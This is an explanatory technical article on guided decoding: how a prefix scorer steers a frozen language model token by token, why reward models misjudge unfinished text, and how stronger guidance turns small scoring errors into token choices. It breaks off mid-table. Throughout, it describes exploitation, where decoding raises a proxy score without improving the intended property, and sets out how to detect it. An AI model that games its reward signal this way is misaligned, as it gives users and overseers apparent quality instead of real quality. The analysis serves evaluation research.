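# How strong token-level guidance exploits imperfect scorers of unfinished text

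## How a scorer steers a language model one token at a time

Guided decoding controls what a language model writes without retraining it. A second model, often much smaller, scores each possible next piece of text, and the decoding program shifts the odds toward the pieces with higher scores. Researchers have used it to make text less toxic, more positive, more formal or more helpful. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from reward signals, places it among the methods that apply such a signal at inference time, when the model is producing text and its parameters stay fixed. The method is practical because a developer can swap the second model, or turn its influence up or down, without changing the first.

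### Tokens, prefixes and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far, called the prefix. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each added token stays in the prefix and affects every later prediction.

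The network outputs a logit for each token, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Papers add a bonus to either the logit or the log-probability. The two are equivalent after renormalizing, because a token's log-probability equals its logit minus an amount that is the same for all tokens.

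In guided decoding, the frozen model that supplies these probabilities is called the base model. The second model is called the prefix scorer because it scores unfinished text.

### Classifiers, reward models and value functions

One kind of prefix scorer is an attribute classifier, which outputs the probability that a text has some property. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, built classifiers for formality, topic and poetic form. Their derivation is Bayes' rule. What they want is the base model's next-token distribution on the condition that the finished text will have attribute a:

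P(token | prefix, a) ∝ P(a | prefix + token) · P(token | prefix)

The base model supplies the last factor and the classifier supplies the one before it. The classifier takes an unfinished text and predicts the chance that the completed text will be, say, formal. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text into all its prefixes and give every prefix the label of the whole. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out that an ordinary text classifier will not work here, because predicting how a text will end up is a very different task from labelling a complete one.

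A reward model outputs a single number for how good a response is. It usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the one they prefer. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the model's score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies a reward model of this kind, trained on complete responses, to prefixes without changing it. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) trains its reward model on texts labeled between 0 and 1 for toxicity or sentiment. The training target at every prefix is the label of the whole text, with later prefixes weighted more heavily.

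A value function, a term from reinforcement learning, gives the expected final reward from the current point. For text, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) define it in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* as the average reward over all the ways the base model might finish the prefix, weighted by their probability. The three kinds of scorer overlap. For example, if the reward is 1 for a formal text and 0 for an informal one, the expected reward of a prefix is the probability that the finished text will be formal, which is what a FUDGE classifier estimates.

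### One decoding step

The procedure that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, set out is typical:

1. Run the base model on the prefix and keep the k likeliest next tokens.
2. Append each of them to the prefix in turn and run the scorer on the k extended prefixes.
3. Multiply each score by a weight β and add the result to the token's log-probability.
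4. Renormalize, so that the k probabilities add up to 1.
5. Draw a token from the new distribution, or take the most probable one, and start again with the longer prefix.

Adding to a log-probability is the same as multiplying the probability, so steps 3 and 4 amount to one rule:

p_guided(v) ∝ p_base(v) · exp(β · r(prefix + v))

Here v is a candidate token, r is the scorer's output and β is the guidance strength. At β = 0 the scorer has no effect, and the model decodes as usual from the k candidates.

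Limiting the candidates to k saves computation, since the scorer has to run on each one. Khanov and colleagues tried k = 10 and 40, and Yang and Klein used 200. The limit also protects the text to some extent, because a token that is unlikely under the base model can't be chosen, however high its score would be. *SyRuP* (2026), which uses a rule of this form to make models follow their system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), gives both reasons.

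Suppose the scorer is meant to detect positive sentiment (the intended property) and the prefix is "The soup was". The example below uses invented numbers, with k = 3 and a low guidance strength, β = 1.

| Next token | Base probability | Score r | exp(β·r) | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.911 | 0.53 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.332 | 0.19 |
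| superb | 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.492 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 1.735, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Superb" is now more probable than "cold", but "fine" is still the most probable. A decoder that always takes the most probable token would therefore choose the same token as without guidance, while one that samples would choose "superb" more often. Adding the same constant to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because it would cancel in the division.

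Khanov and colleagues write the guidance strength as w, and Mudgal and colleagues write it as λ. The same value can have different effects with different scorers. RAD's scores lie between 0 and 1, so β is the largest bonus a token can get. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such ceiling, so the same β may have a slight effect with one model and a strong effect with another. For a FUDGE classifier, the one principled setting is β = 1, which gives Bayes' rule exactly when r is the logarithm of the attribute's probability. Yang and Klein mention that the strength could be increased, but they note that this departs from their derivation and don't do it.

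### Distance from the base model

KL divergence measures how far guidance has moved the distribution. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each token's guided probability to its base probability, averaged using the guided probabilities as weights. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the soup example, it is about 0.04 nats. The steps add up over a response, so a hundred tokens with shifts of that size would total about 4 nats.

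Best-of-n, the other common way to use a scorer without retraining, draws n complete responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, so the scorer never has to evaluate unfinished text. Its divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 nats for n = 10.

### What an ideal scorer would output

For each extended prefix, an ideal scorer would output the expected reward of the finished text. Mudgal and colleagues justify this formally. They evaluate each rule for choosing the next token by taking β times the improvement it brings in expected final reward and subtracting its KL divergence from the base model. The only rule that maximizes this difference is the formula above with the true value function in place of r.

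Such a score is a forecast, so it can be high for a prefix that does not yet show the property. When Yang and Klein steered a model toward the topic of space, it wrote of a "mysterious ship". The list of space words that defined the topic did not include "ship", but the phrase made it easy to get to "Earth", which was on the list.

Learned scorers only approximate the forecast. Computing it properly would take many completions of every candidate at every step, but training usually relies on one. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) notes that a common recipe gives each prefix the reward of the single ending that followed it. A reward model trained only on complete responses has no target for unfinished text. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, compared such models' scores halfway through pairs of responses and found them close to chance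 for five of seven models. The training method the paper proposes as a remedy still yields only an approximate expectation. Mudgal and colleagues' value function is also defined as if the base model wrote the rest of the text, whereas in practice the scorer keeps steering every later token.

The reward being forecast is usually a proxy too. On held-out pairs of responses from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues' reward model agreed with the human preference 71% of the time. Their two prefix scorers, trained to predict that model's reward, agreed about 63% of the time, even when given the complete responses. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human labels, but even a scorer that predicted this reward perfectly would differ from people's choices on about three pairs in ten.

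### Fluency loss, short-sighted choices and exploitation

The proxy score is the number that the guiding scorer gives to a text. An independent measure is a judgement of the intended property by people or a model not involved in the guiding. Having both lets us distinguish three things that are easily confused under the description "guidance made the text worse".

Guidance can make text less fluent even when the scorer is perfect, because it moves probability toward tokens that the scorer favors, and the base model may consider those tokens less likely. Yang and Klein's hardest test was to complete rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter. Their guided lines scored lower than the base model's on an automatic grammar measure, 0.44 against 0.52. But a rule-based checker found that 44% of the guided lines met all the formal requirements, compared with none of the base model's.

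Short-sightedness is a different failure, in which the decoder picks the token that scores best now, although it leads to a finished text that the scorer itself rates lower. In one of the couplets, the opening line ended in "fear", and the reply had to rhyme with it on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, a short-sighted decoder could have chosen "clear", which fitted and rhymed but would have put the rhyme too early. FUDGE, whose scorer looks to the end of the line, put in "pretty" first and reached "clear" on the tenth syllable. The sign of short-sightedness is a lower proxy score than expected on the finished text. Khanov and colleagues suspect that something similar made their own reward fall at high weights.

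Exploitation occurs when the decoder selects text that the scorer overrates, so the proxy score rises because of the scorer's errors, without a matching gain in the intended property. For example, a sentiment scorer that overrates the word "wonderful" will reward a string of "wonderful"s. The proxy score can't distinguish exploitation from success, because it rises in both cases. Fluency can't either, since a drop in fluency may be just an ordinary side effect of guidance, and a perfectly fluent text may still lack the property. Only an independent measure of the property can establish exploitation.

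Published evaluations vary in how much they rely on the reward model that guided the decoding. Khanov and colleagues used that same model to compute their average reward, which cannot rule out exploitation by itself, so they added comparisons by GPT-4. Rashid and colleagues used a different reward model, along with GPT-4 and, on one dataset, human raters. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues avoided the problem by using response length as the reward, since counting tokens measures length directly.

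An evaluator may also be only partly independent of the reward model that guides generation. Deng and Raffel measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an outside scoring service, and sentiment with a separate classifier. That classifier was trained on SST-2, a set of movie reviews that was also part of the reward model's training data. An error that both models learned from those reviews would raise both scores, so comparing them would not reveal it.

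## Why scorers misjudge unfinished text

Guided decoding chooses between candidates for the next token, so a scorer's errors do harm when they wrongly favor one candidate over another, but not when they raise every candidate's score equally. Some harmful errors arise because the scorer never learned to score prefixes. Others come from training labels that fit the finished text better than the prefix, or from text unlike anything in the training data.

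### Reward models trained only on complete responses

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of two finished responses, so changing a reward model's score for a prefix leaves the loss unchanged. Rashid and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a reward model that minimizes the loss on complete responses may assign any real number to a prefix. Their proof treats a text's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training fixes the total for a complete response, but many sets of contributions give the same total, and each set implies different prefix scores.

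They illustrate the theorem with a reward model that scores complete responses correctly and gives every prefix zero. In the decoding rule, a score of zero multiplies a candidate's probability by exp(β · 0) = 1, however large β is, so the base model writes as though unguided. The scorer can affect the choice of candidate only where the text might end, because a candidate that ends the text completes it and is scored correctly. The example therefore shows a failure to guide rather than exploitation, which would need prefix scores that differ between candidates and steer the model toward text without the intended property.

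The theorem also covers only what training allows, not what a trained model does. It treats the score of each prefix as a free quantity. A real reward model is a neural network that applies the same weights to prefixes and complete responses, so what it learns from complete responses will also shape its prefix scores. For example, a prefix that stops at the end of a sentence may look much like a short answer. Experiments are needed to measure how wrong the prefix scores are in practice.

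### Measured accuracy on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues tested a reward model on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. With ties removed, the reward model's ranking matched theirs on 80% of the whole pairs, but only on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones. Each length had about ten pairs, so these percentages are rough.

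Nikulkov's larger comparison covered reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 84% to 93.5% on complete responses but 48% to 60% halfway through a response, where most models were close to chance.

One might suspect that the first half simply doesn't reveal which response will win. But Nikulkov also trained versions of the same models with extra loss terms that pull each prefix's score toward the final one. For the largest model, this raised halfway accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%, with accuracy on complete responses practically unchanged. So the first halves contained most of the evidence, and the ordinary model's prefix scores failed to reflect it. (The gain was not uniform. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, halfway accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.)

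The ordinary models' scores also jumped from token to token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change was 9.18, or a typical jump of about three points per token. With the extra loss terms, the typical jump was about a quarter of a point. In one example, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response had 10 where 8 should be. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout. Token-level guidance compares prefixes that differ only in their last token, so this noise is likely to affect the comparison directly.

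Reward models did better in other measurements. *InCo-DPO* (2025) sampled five responses per prompt and found a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens and its score for the whole response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored responses to 50 prompts in successive blocks of tokens. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

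These correlations are limited evidence that scorers can judge unfinished text, because both appear to pool responses to different prompts. Some prompts get high scores whatever the response, which alone makes early and final scores rise together. A guided decoder, however, compares only continuations of the same prompt. In *InCo-DPO*, some responses were also shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final texts were identical.

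In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) truncated pairs of responses to the same prompt and checked whether reward models still scored the eventual winner higher. They did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. The 5-token figure is weak evidence of error, since even an ideal forecaster could predict little from an opening like "I'm sorry to hear". When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 instead judged the truncated texts, as stand-ins for people, the reward models agreed with those judgements more than 65% of the time at every length. A reward model may therefore judge the text so far reasonably well and still be poor at forecasting how it will turn out, which is what guidance needs.

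Early text carries a lot of information about the outcome. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on responses cut to 40% or 50% of their tokens. These models did about as well as models trained on the full responses on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Together with Nikulkov's retraining result, this suggests that much of the error on prefixes comes from the training method.

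### Training on prefixes

The obvious fix is to include prefixes in the training data, but nobody has labelled them. Rashid and colleagues note that human annotators find it hard to compare unfinished texts. Most preference datasets also contain only complete texts. Each method therefore takes its prefix labels from finished texts, and each leaves some error.

Deng and Raffel train RAD's scorer with what they call a cumulative squared loss. For a text of l tokens with label y, it is

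L = [1·(r₁ − y)² + 2·(r₂ − y)² + … + l·(r_l − y)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the scorer's output after t tokens. In a text of 20 tokens, the full text counts for 9.5% of the loss and the first token alone for 0.5%.

Every prefix of a training text has the full text's label y as its target. If a comment opens with "I read your whole post and" and ends in an insult, the polite opening is therefore labeled toxic too. If thousands of comments began with these words, the squared loss would be lowest at the average of their labels, which is a proper forecast. But beyond the first few words, almost every prefix in a dataset occurs only once, so the scorer has to generalize from similar prefixes, and its forecast is only as good as that similarity. The average also reflects how people on a comment site continue their sentences, which may differ from how the base model would. Even so, the toxicity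 scorer reached a squared error of 0.0147 on test data, a typical error of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry loss but apply it at every prefix length i:

L_i = −log σ(r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser))

The prefixes inherit the label of the full responses. According to Lemma 2, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scorer learns values r for which σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals the probability, in the preference data, that a response beginning with a beats one beginning with b. With real data, the inherited label can be wrong about the prefix, because a response may start badly and recover. This seems common for short prefixes. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the language-model judges' preference between two prefixes matched the inherited label less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than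 65% at 50. A rate below 50% is odd, though, and may reflect how the judges handle five-token fragments more than it reflects the labels.

Controlled Decoding trains a prefix scorer to predict the value of a partial response, meaning the average reward it would receive if the base model completed it. Mudgal and colleagues have a reward model score complete responses, and they train the prefix scorer in one of two ways. In CD-FUDGE, the base model writes the responses, and the target for every prefix is the reward of the complete response it came from. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss for the true value function, so the randomness of single endings averages out in principle, but with limited data the scorer remains noisy. In CD-Q, the responses need not come from the base model. The target for a prefix is the average of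 the scorer's own outputs for each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities, except at the end of the text, where the target is the actual reward. This removes the randomness of a single ending, but errors about later prefixes can spread to earlier ones.

When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, but the two performed alike on preference data. There, both were about as accurate on the training pairs as on the test pairs, so overfitting can't explain why they fell short of the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. The reward model's own errors also pass into both scorers.

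### Does prefix training help?

Rashid and colleagues compare their method, PARGS, with Khanov and colleagues' ARGS, which uses a reward model trained on complete responses. ARGS always takes the best-scoring token, while PARGS samples. Rashid and colleagues therefore also tested PARGS-G, which takes the best-scoring token and differs from ARGS mainly in how its scorer was trained. The table shows the average reward over 100 samples, as scored by a separate reward model, with standard errors. The last row shows BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with reference translations.

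| Task and base model | Unguided | ARGS | PARGS-G | PARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 ± 0.28 | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 2.06 ± 0.20 | 2.36 ± 0.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
| General instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| English–German translation (BLEU), Gemma 2B | 31.7 ± 3.6 | 29.4 ± 3.4 | 33.2 ± 3.5 | not run |

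PARGS clearly beat ARGS in summarization (p < 0.00001), and GPT-4 preferred its summaries in 73% of comparisons. Some of the gain comes from sampling, since the greedy version, PARGS-G, was only half a point ahead of ARGS. On general instructions the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). In dialogue PARGS gained only 0.09, less than half a standard error (p = 0.46), and the two greedy versions tied.

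In translation, ARGS scored 2.3 points below the unguided model. If real, this drop would mean that the prefix scores were actively misleading, because a scorer that gave every prefix zero would have left the translations almost unchanged. But the margins of error are above 3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The worst case that Theorem 1 permits did not occur in summarization, where ARGS scored far above the unguided model. The comparison isn't exact, because the unguided model sampled its tokens, but arbitrary prefix scores would be unlikely to produce a gap of 1.7 points.

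A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), provides a partial check. It ran both methods again on Reddit summaries, with Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and a new reward model. ARGS scored 1.46 ± 0.16 and PARGS 1.56 ± 0.19 over 100 samples. In dialogue, ARGS scored 1.41 ± 0.18 and PARGS 1.63 ± 0.17 over 50 samples. PARGS was ahead both times, but by little more than one standard error at most. The benefit of prefix training seems to depend heavily on the models involved.

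### Average endings and best endings

The 2025 paper also argues that scorers trained on prefixes can go wrong even with unlimited training. In its counterexample for PARGS, the best possible response and two bad ones begin with prefix A, and one decent response begins with prefix B. The decent response loses to the best one but beats both bad ones, so A wins one of three comparisons and PARGS learns σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1/3. B therefore gets the higher score, although only A can lead to the best response. The scores reflect how often each prefix led to the preferred response in the dataset, which depends on what the dataset's contributors happened to write.

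The counterexample for Controlled Decoding depends on how the base model continues each prefix. After prefix A, the base model is equally likely to write a response with a reward of 6 or −6. After prefix B, it always writes one with a reward of 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the scorer gives B the higher score.

This correctly forecasts what the base model would do, but it becomes an error because guidance continues after the choice. With β = 1 and accurate scores, a decoder that had chosen A would then pick the response worth 6 more than 99.999% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would pick that response only 77% of the time, for an expected reward of about 3.2, and B would be the better choice. The right score for a prefix therefore depends on how strongly the scorer will steer the rest of the text.

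Rashid and colleagues propose a scorer called FaRMA that rates a prefix by its best possible ending. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and a second loss that pushes the score of each prefix toward the highest score among its one-token extensions:

½ [V(prefix) − max over v of V(prefix + v)]²

Repeatedly taking the maximum score over all possible next tokens carries the reward of the best ending back to the start. Each maximum takes little compute because the network scores all next tokens at once. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix of the best response always scores at least as high as any other prefix. FaRMA scored 2.05 ± 0.15 on the summaries, and guided decoding took 5 minutes instead of about 30. In dialogue, FaRMA scored 1.80 ± 0.18, within the error of PARGS.

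This target has its own upward bias. The best ending may be one that the decoder will never find, so a poor opening can score high because an unlikely ending would rescue it. Also, when a network's scores contain errors, the highest of many thousands tends to be an overestimate. Reinforcement learning researchers know this problem well from other methods that train on a maximum. It matters here because exploitation depends on overrated continuations. The choices in the two counterexamples are short-sighted instead, since the decoder misses a text that the reward itself rates higher.

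### Surface cues

A scorer learns from labels which texts have a property, without learning what the property consists of. If most positive reviews in the training data contain "wonderful", the scorer will give the word weight. This cue is reliable as long as people write "wonderful" because they liked the film. But a decoder can produce the word just because it scores well, and the training data contain few examples of strings of praise words with low labels.

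Cues such as keywords have more influence when text is unfinished, because an early keyword may be most of the evidence available. Training a scorer on unfinished texts that inherit the finished text's label adds to this, because every early word is credited with the final outcome. Xie and colleagues warn that a scorer trained only to match final outcomes may become biased toward specific patterns at the expense of meaning.

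Some scorers depend on a cue by design. Yang and Klein, for instance, defined their topics by lists of words. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes another such scorer, built to make image captions more complete. An object detector lists what is in the image, a language tool picks out the objects named in the caption, and the score is the number of named objects that match the list, divided by the length of the list. Naming an object that isn't there doesn't lower the score. Under this formula, "dog" and "puppy" could both count as matches for a single dog.

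Mañas and colleagues used this scorer to choose among 30 candidates for each sentence of a caption. With this scorer alone, the captions mentioned 85.2% of the objects in the images, compared with 81.3% under ordinary decoding. But the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 15% to 24%. Strictly speaking, the scorer worked, because completeness improved. This would count as exploitation only if the intended property were a good caption and the number of matching words were a proxy for it. Mañas and colleagues knew about the limitation and paired the scorer with another that penalizes invented objects.

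### Text unlike the training data

A scorer returns a number for any string of tokens, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible number for strings that no person would write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) examined repetitive, meaningless responses that reward models rate above reference answers written by GPT-5. For a reward model based on Llama, the researchers cut these responses off every 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions had negative scores on average, and the average stayed below the reference answers' mean of 17.48 at lengths up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it rose from about 7 to more than 30.

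Here the reward model misjudges the complete text, but its scores for most of the prefixes are unremarkable. The result shows that a scorer's output for strange text can change abruptly with length, so a check at one length doesn't guarantee accuracy at another. It doesn't show that token-level guidance would find such text, because a decoder that followed prefix scores would have had little reason to start generating it.

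Guided text will usually be less strange than this, particularly if the decoder considers only the base model's likeliest tokens. Scorers also tolerate moderate changes in the source of the text. Mudgal and colleagues trained a CD-Q scorer for one PaLM 2 model and used it to guide two others, choosing between blocks of several tokens. It still did about as well as best-of-n. Nikulkov likewise found that when the source changed, the retrained models' accuracy fell no more on prefixes than on complete responses. Neither test involved text that a decoder had selected under strong guidance, which should differ most from the training data.

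### Mismatched tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. If the base model and the scorer don't share one, the scorer has to split the candidate text again with its own tokenizer. A candidate that is a natural unit for the base model may then be split into a sequence of fragments that was rare in the scorer's training data.

Deng and Raffel suggest that RAD worked less well on LLaMA than on GPT-2 because differences in tokenization distorted the scores. Their toxicity scorer was a small GPT-2 model, which shares a tokenizer with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. At β = 100, guidance cut this share from 25.7% to 0.5% for GPT-2 Large, but only from 21.2% to 7.2% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They recommend using a scorer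 from the same family as the base model.

They didn't test this explanation separately, and there are others. If LLaMA concentrates more probability on its most likely tokens, the same bonus will change which token is chosen less often, even with perfect scores. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was also slightly higher for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, at 8.1%, although all the LLaMA models use the same tokenizer. Guidance can also be useful despite a tokenizer mismatch. In the 2024 summarization experiment by Rashid and colleagues, it produced a large improvement even though the scorer was a DeBERTa model, whose tokenizer differs from GPT-2's.

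Even with a shared tokenizer, a token can end in the middle of a word. Mañas and colleagues point out that a reward model's score depends partly on how well-formed the text is, so a promising continuation may get a low score just because its last word is incomplete. For this reason they score captions only at the ends of sentences, which a method that has to choose every token cannot do.

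## How stronger guidance turns small scoring errors into token choices

A candidate token's score is the value an ideal scorer would output plus an error:

r(prefix + v) = value(v) + error(v)

The guidance strength β multiplies the sum of the value and the error, so increasing β amplifies both. Whether this does harm depends on how the candidates compare with each other.

### The strength at which a bad token wins

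Take a suitable token g and an unsuitable token b, with base probabilities p(g) and p(b). Dividing one guided probability by the other removes the normalizing total:

p_guided(b) / p_guided(g) = [p(b) / p(g)] · exp(β · (r(b) − r(g)))

If the scorer rates b above g, this ratio grows exponentially with β. It reaches 1 at

β = log(p(g) / p(b)) / (r(b) − r(g))

and above this crossover b is the more probable of the two.

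Suppose the base model gives g a probability of 0.40 and b only 0.002, and the scorer rates b higher by 0.05. The logarithm of 0.40/0.002 is about 5.3, and dividing that by 0.05 puts the crossover at β ≈ 106.

| β | Factor by which the scores favor b | b's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 148 | 43% |
| 200 | 22,026 | 99% |

These strengths are realistic for scores between 0 and 1, since Deng and Raffel ran RAD at β = 100. A gap of 0.05 is less than half the typical error of their toxicity scorer. However, candidates that extend the same prefix probably share much of that error, and the shared part cancels when their scores are compared.

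The base model's protection against a bad token grows slowly as the token becomes rarer. If b were ten times rarer, the crossover would rise only from 106 to 152. If the score gap doubled to 0.10, the crossover would fall to 53.

The scorer ranks b above g only if it overrates b relative to g by more than the true difference in their values. If g is really worth 0.30 more than b, the scorer has to overrate b relative to g by 0.35 to produce the gap in the example. If that error is below 0.30, g keeps the higher score, and stronger guidance makes b even less likely. So a higher β helps at steps where the scorer ranks the candidates correctly and hurts where it doesn't.

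With only these two candidates, a decoder that always takes the most probable token switches from g to b at the crossover, while one that samples can pick b at much weaker guidance. If every step of a 100-token response offered this same pair, b would appear at least once in 39% of sampled responses without guidance and in 74% at β = 20.

### When the base model only supplies the candidates

As β grows, differences in base probability matter less. In the limit, the decoder picks the highest-scoring of the k candidates, and the base model only supplies the list. A fixed k makes this list a weak safeguard. When the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99, a list of 40 still includes 39 others with a combined probability of at most 0.01, and the decoder will pick any of these that scores highest. A step that always picks a token with a base probability of 0.002 adds 6.2 nats of KL divergence,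 compared with 0.04 in the soup example.

A longer list also gives more chances for an overrated candidate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate this effect for a program that keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. They treat each score as true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and they assume that one candidate is right and the rest are equally wrong. On average, the best score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by about

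σ · √(2 log(n − 1))

while the single right candidate gets no such bonus. This approximation is too high for short lists. A more exact expression in the same paper gives about 1.5σ for ten candidates and 2.2σ for forty. Once the bonus exceeds the real gap in quality, choosing the highest score tends to favor a wrong candidate.

The calculation is for whole reasoning steps, which the program samples and scores separately. For tokens that extend the same prefix, σ should count only the part of the error that differs between candidates. The result is closest to token-level guidance when β is very large, because at smaller β the base probabilities still have some influence.

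Dalal and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,975 reasoning questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their widest search chose among 16 candidates at each step. When candidates were scored by the model's own confidence in the text, this search left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. When a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps scored them instead, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The effect of the search therefore depended on the scorer. The confidence score may have failed because it is consistently higher for fluent text, whereas the theory assumes random noise. The search was also too narrow to test the predicted decline with the reward model.

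In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance strength. Their method samples up to five next steps from the base model and weights each by its score raised to a power α, which is equivalent to using the logarithm of the score with β = α. The score combines the step's estimated correctness with the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. The method then takes a vote among five guided solutions. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 59.5% at α = 1, 61.9% at 5, 63.1% at 10 and 62.5% at 20, compared with 53.0% for a vote among five unguided solutions.

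Strong guidance did little harm here, perhaps because the candidates were sampled. A step with a base probability of 0.002 would appear among five samples only about 1% of the time, while a list of the k most likely tokens can include such a candidate at every position. With the step-correctness scorer alone and the same vote, sampling at α = 10 reached 61.8%, while beam search, which keeps only the best-scoring partial solutions, reached 57.0%. Beam search also discards whole partial solutions, so stronger selection may not explain the whole difference.

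### How errors build up

A bias too small to notice at one step can distort a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. The reward is 1 for a text without c and 0 otherwise. With accurate scores, the guided model would never write c and would write a and b with equal probability.

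If the scorer's values are 10% too high for every prefix ending in a, the decoder chooses that letter 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 50 to 52, well within the usual variation of about 5 either way. In 10,000 letters, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, while the usual variation is only about 50. At that length, almost no text from this decoder would look like a correctly sampled one. The distance between the decoder's distribution and the correct one grows roughly in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until they hardly overlap. This is distortion rather than exploitation, because the texts still contain no c and earn the full reward.

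Stronger guidance increases the bias at every step. If the decoder raises the scores to the power α = 10, the 10% error becomes a factor of 2.6, and a's share rises to 72%. With accurate scores, a's share would stay at 50% at any strength.

Errors build up this way only when scores are inconsistent from one prefix to the next. In the example, the extra 10% disappears as soon as b follows a. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not compound if the scorer is the exact value function for some other reward, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a scorer fitted to sampled endings. They also trained scorers for the letter task and compared the ordinary decoder with one that can delete letters and try again. The decoder that can delete letters stayed closer to the correct distribution, and its advantage grew with length.

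The scorer in the example makes the same 10% error throughout. In practice, errors are likely to grow, because each bad token becomes part of the prefix for the next step. The new prefix is less like the training data, so the next scores are less reliable. Suppose this doubles the gap in favor of a bad token from 0.05 to 0.10. With β still at 80, the bad token's share of the pair would rise from 21% to 94%.

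The base model can add to the problem, because language models tend to continue repetition already in the text. If one appearance of b raises its base probability from 0.002 to 0.02, the crossover falls from 106 to 60, even if the scores stay the same.

The evidence that scores get less reliable as a text goes wrong is mostly indirect. Fadeeva and colleagues tested wider beam searches on samples of 100 problems. These searches remained competitive on a mathematics benchmark related to the scorers' training data, but on olympiad problems and science questions, which were further from that data, accuracy began to fall as the search widened. This suggests that selection is riskier on unfamiliar text, but the tests compared different kinds of problems rather than earlier and later parts of the same text.

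### Why some scorers keep rewarding repetition

Only score differences between candidates matter, so whether a decoder repeats a keyword depends on its marginal gain, or how much higher the text scores with one more keyword than with some other token. Suppose one scorer adds 0.15 for every keyword. A second scorer outputs the probability that the text is on topic, which starts at 0.50, and each keyword raises its logit by 1. Other tokens leave both scores unchanged. At β = 20, guidance multiplies the odds of writing another keyword as follows.

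| Keyword | Probability before and after | Gain | Factor, probability scorer | Factor, fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.23 | 102 | 20 |
| 2nd | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.15 | 20 | 20 |
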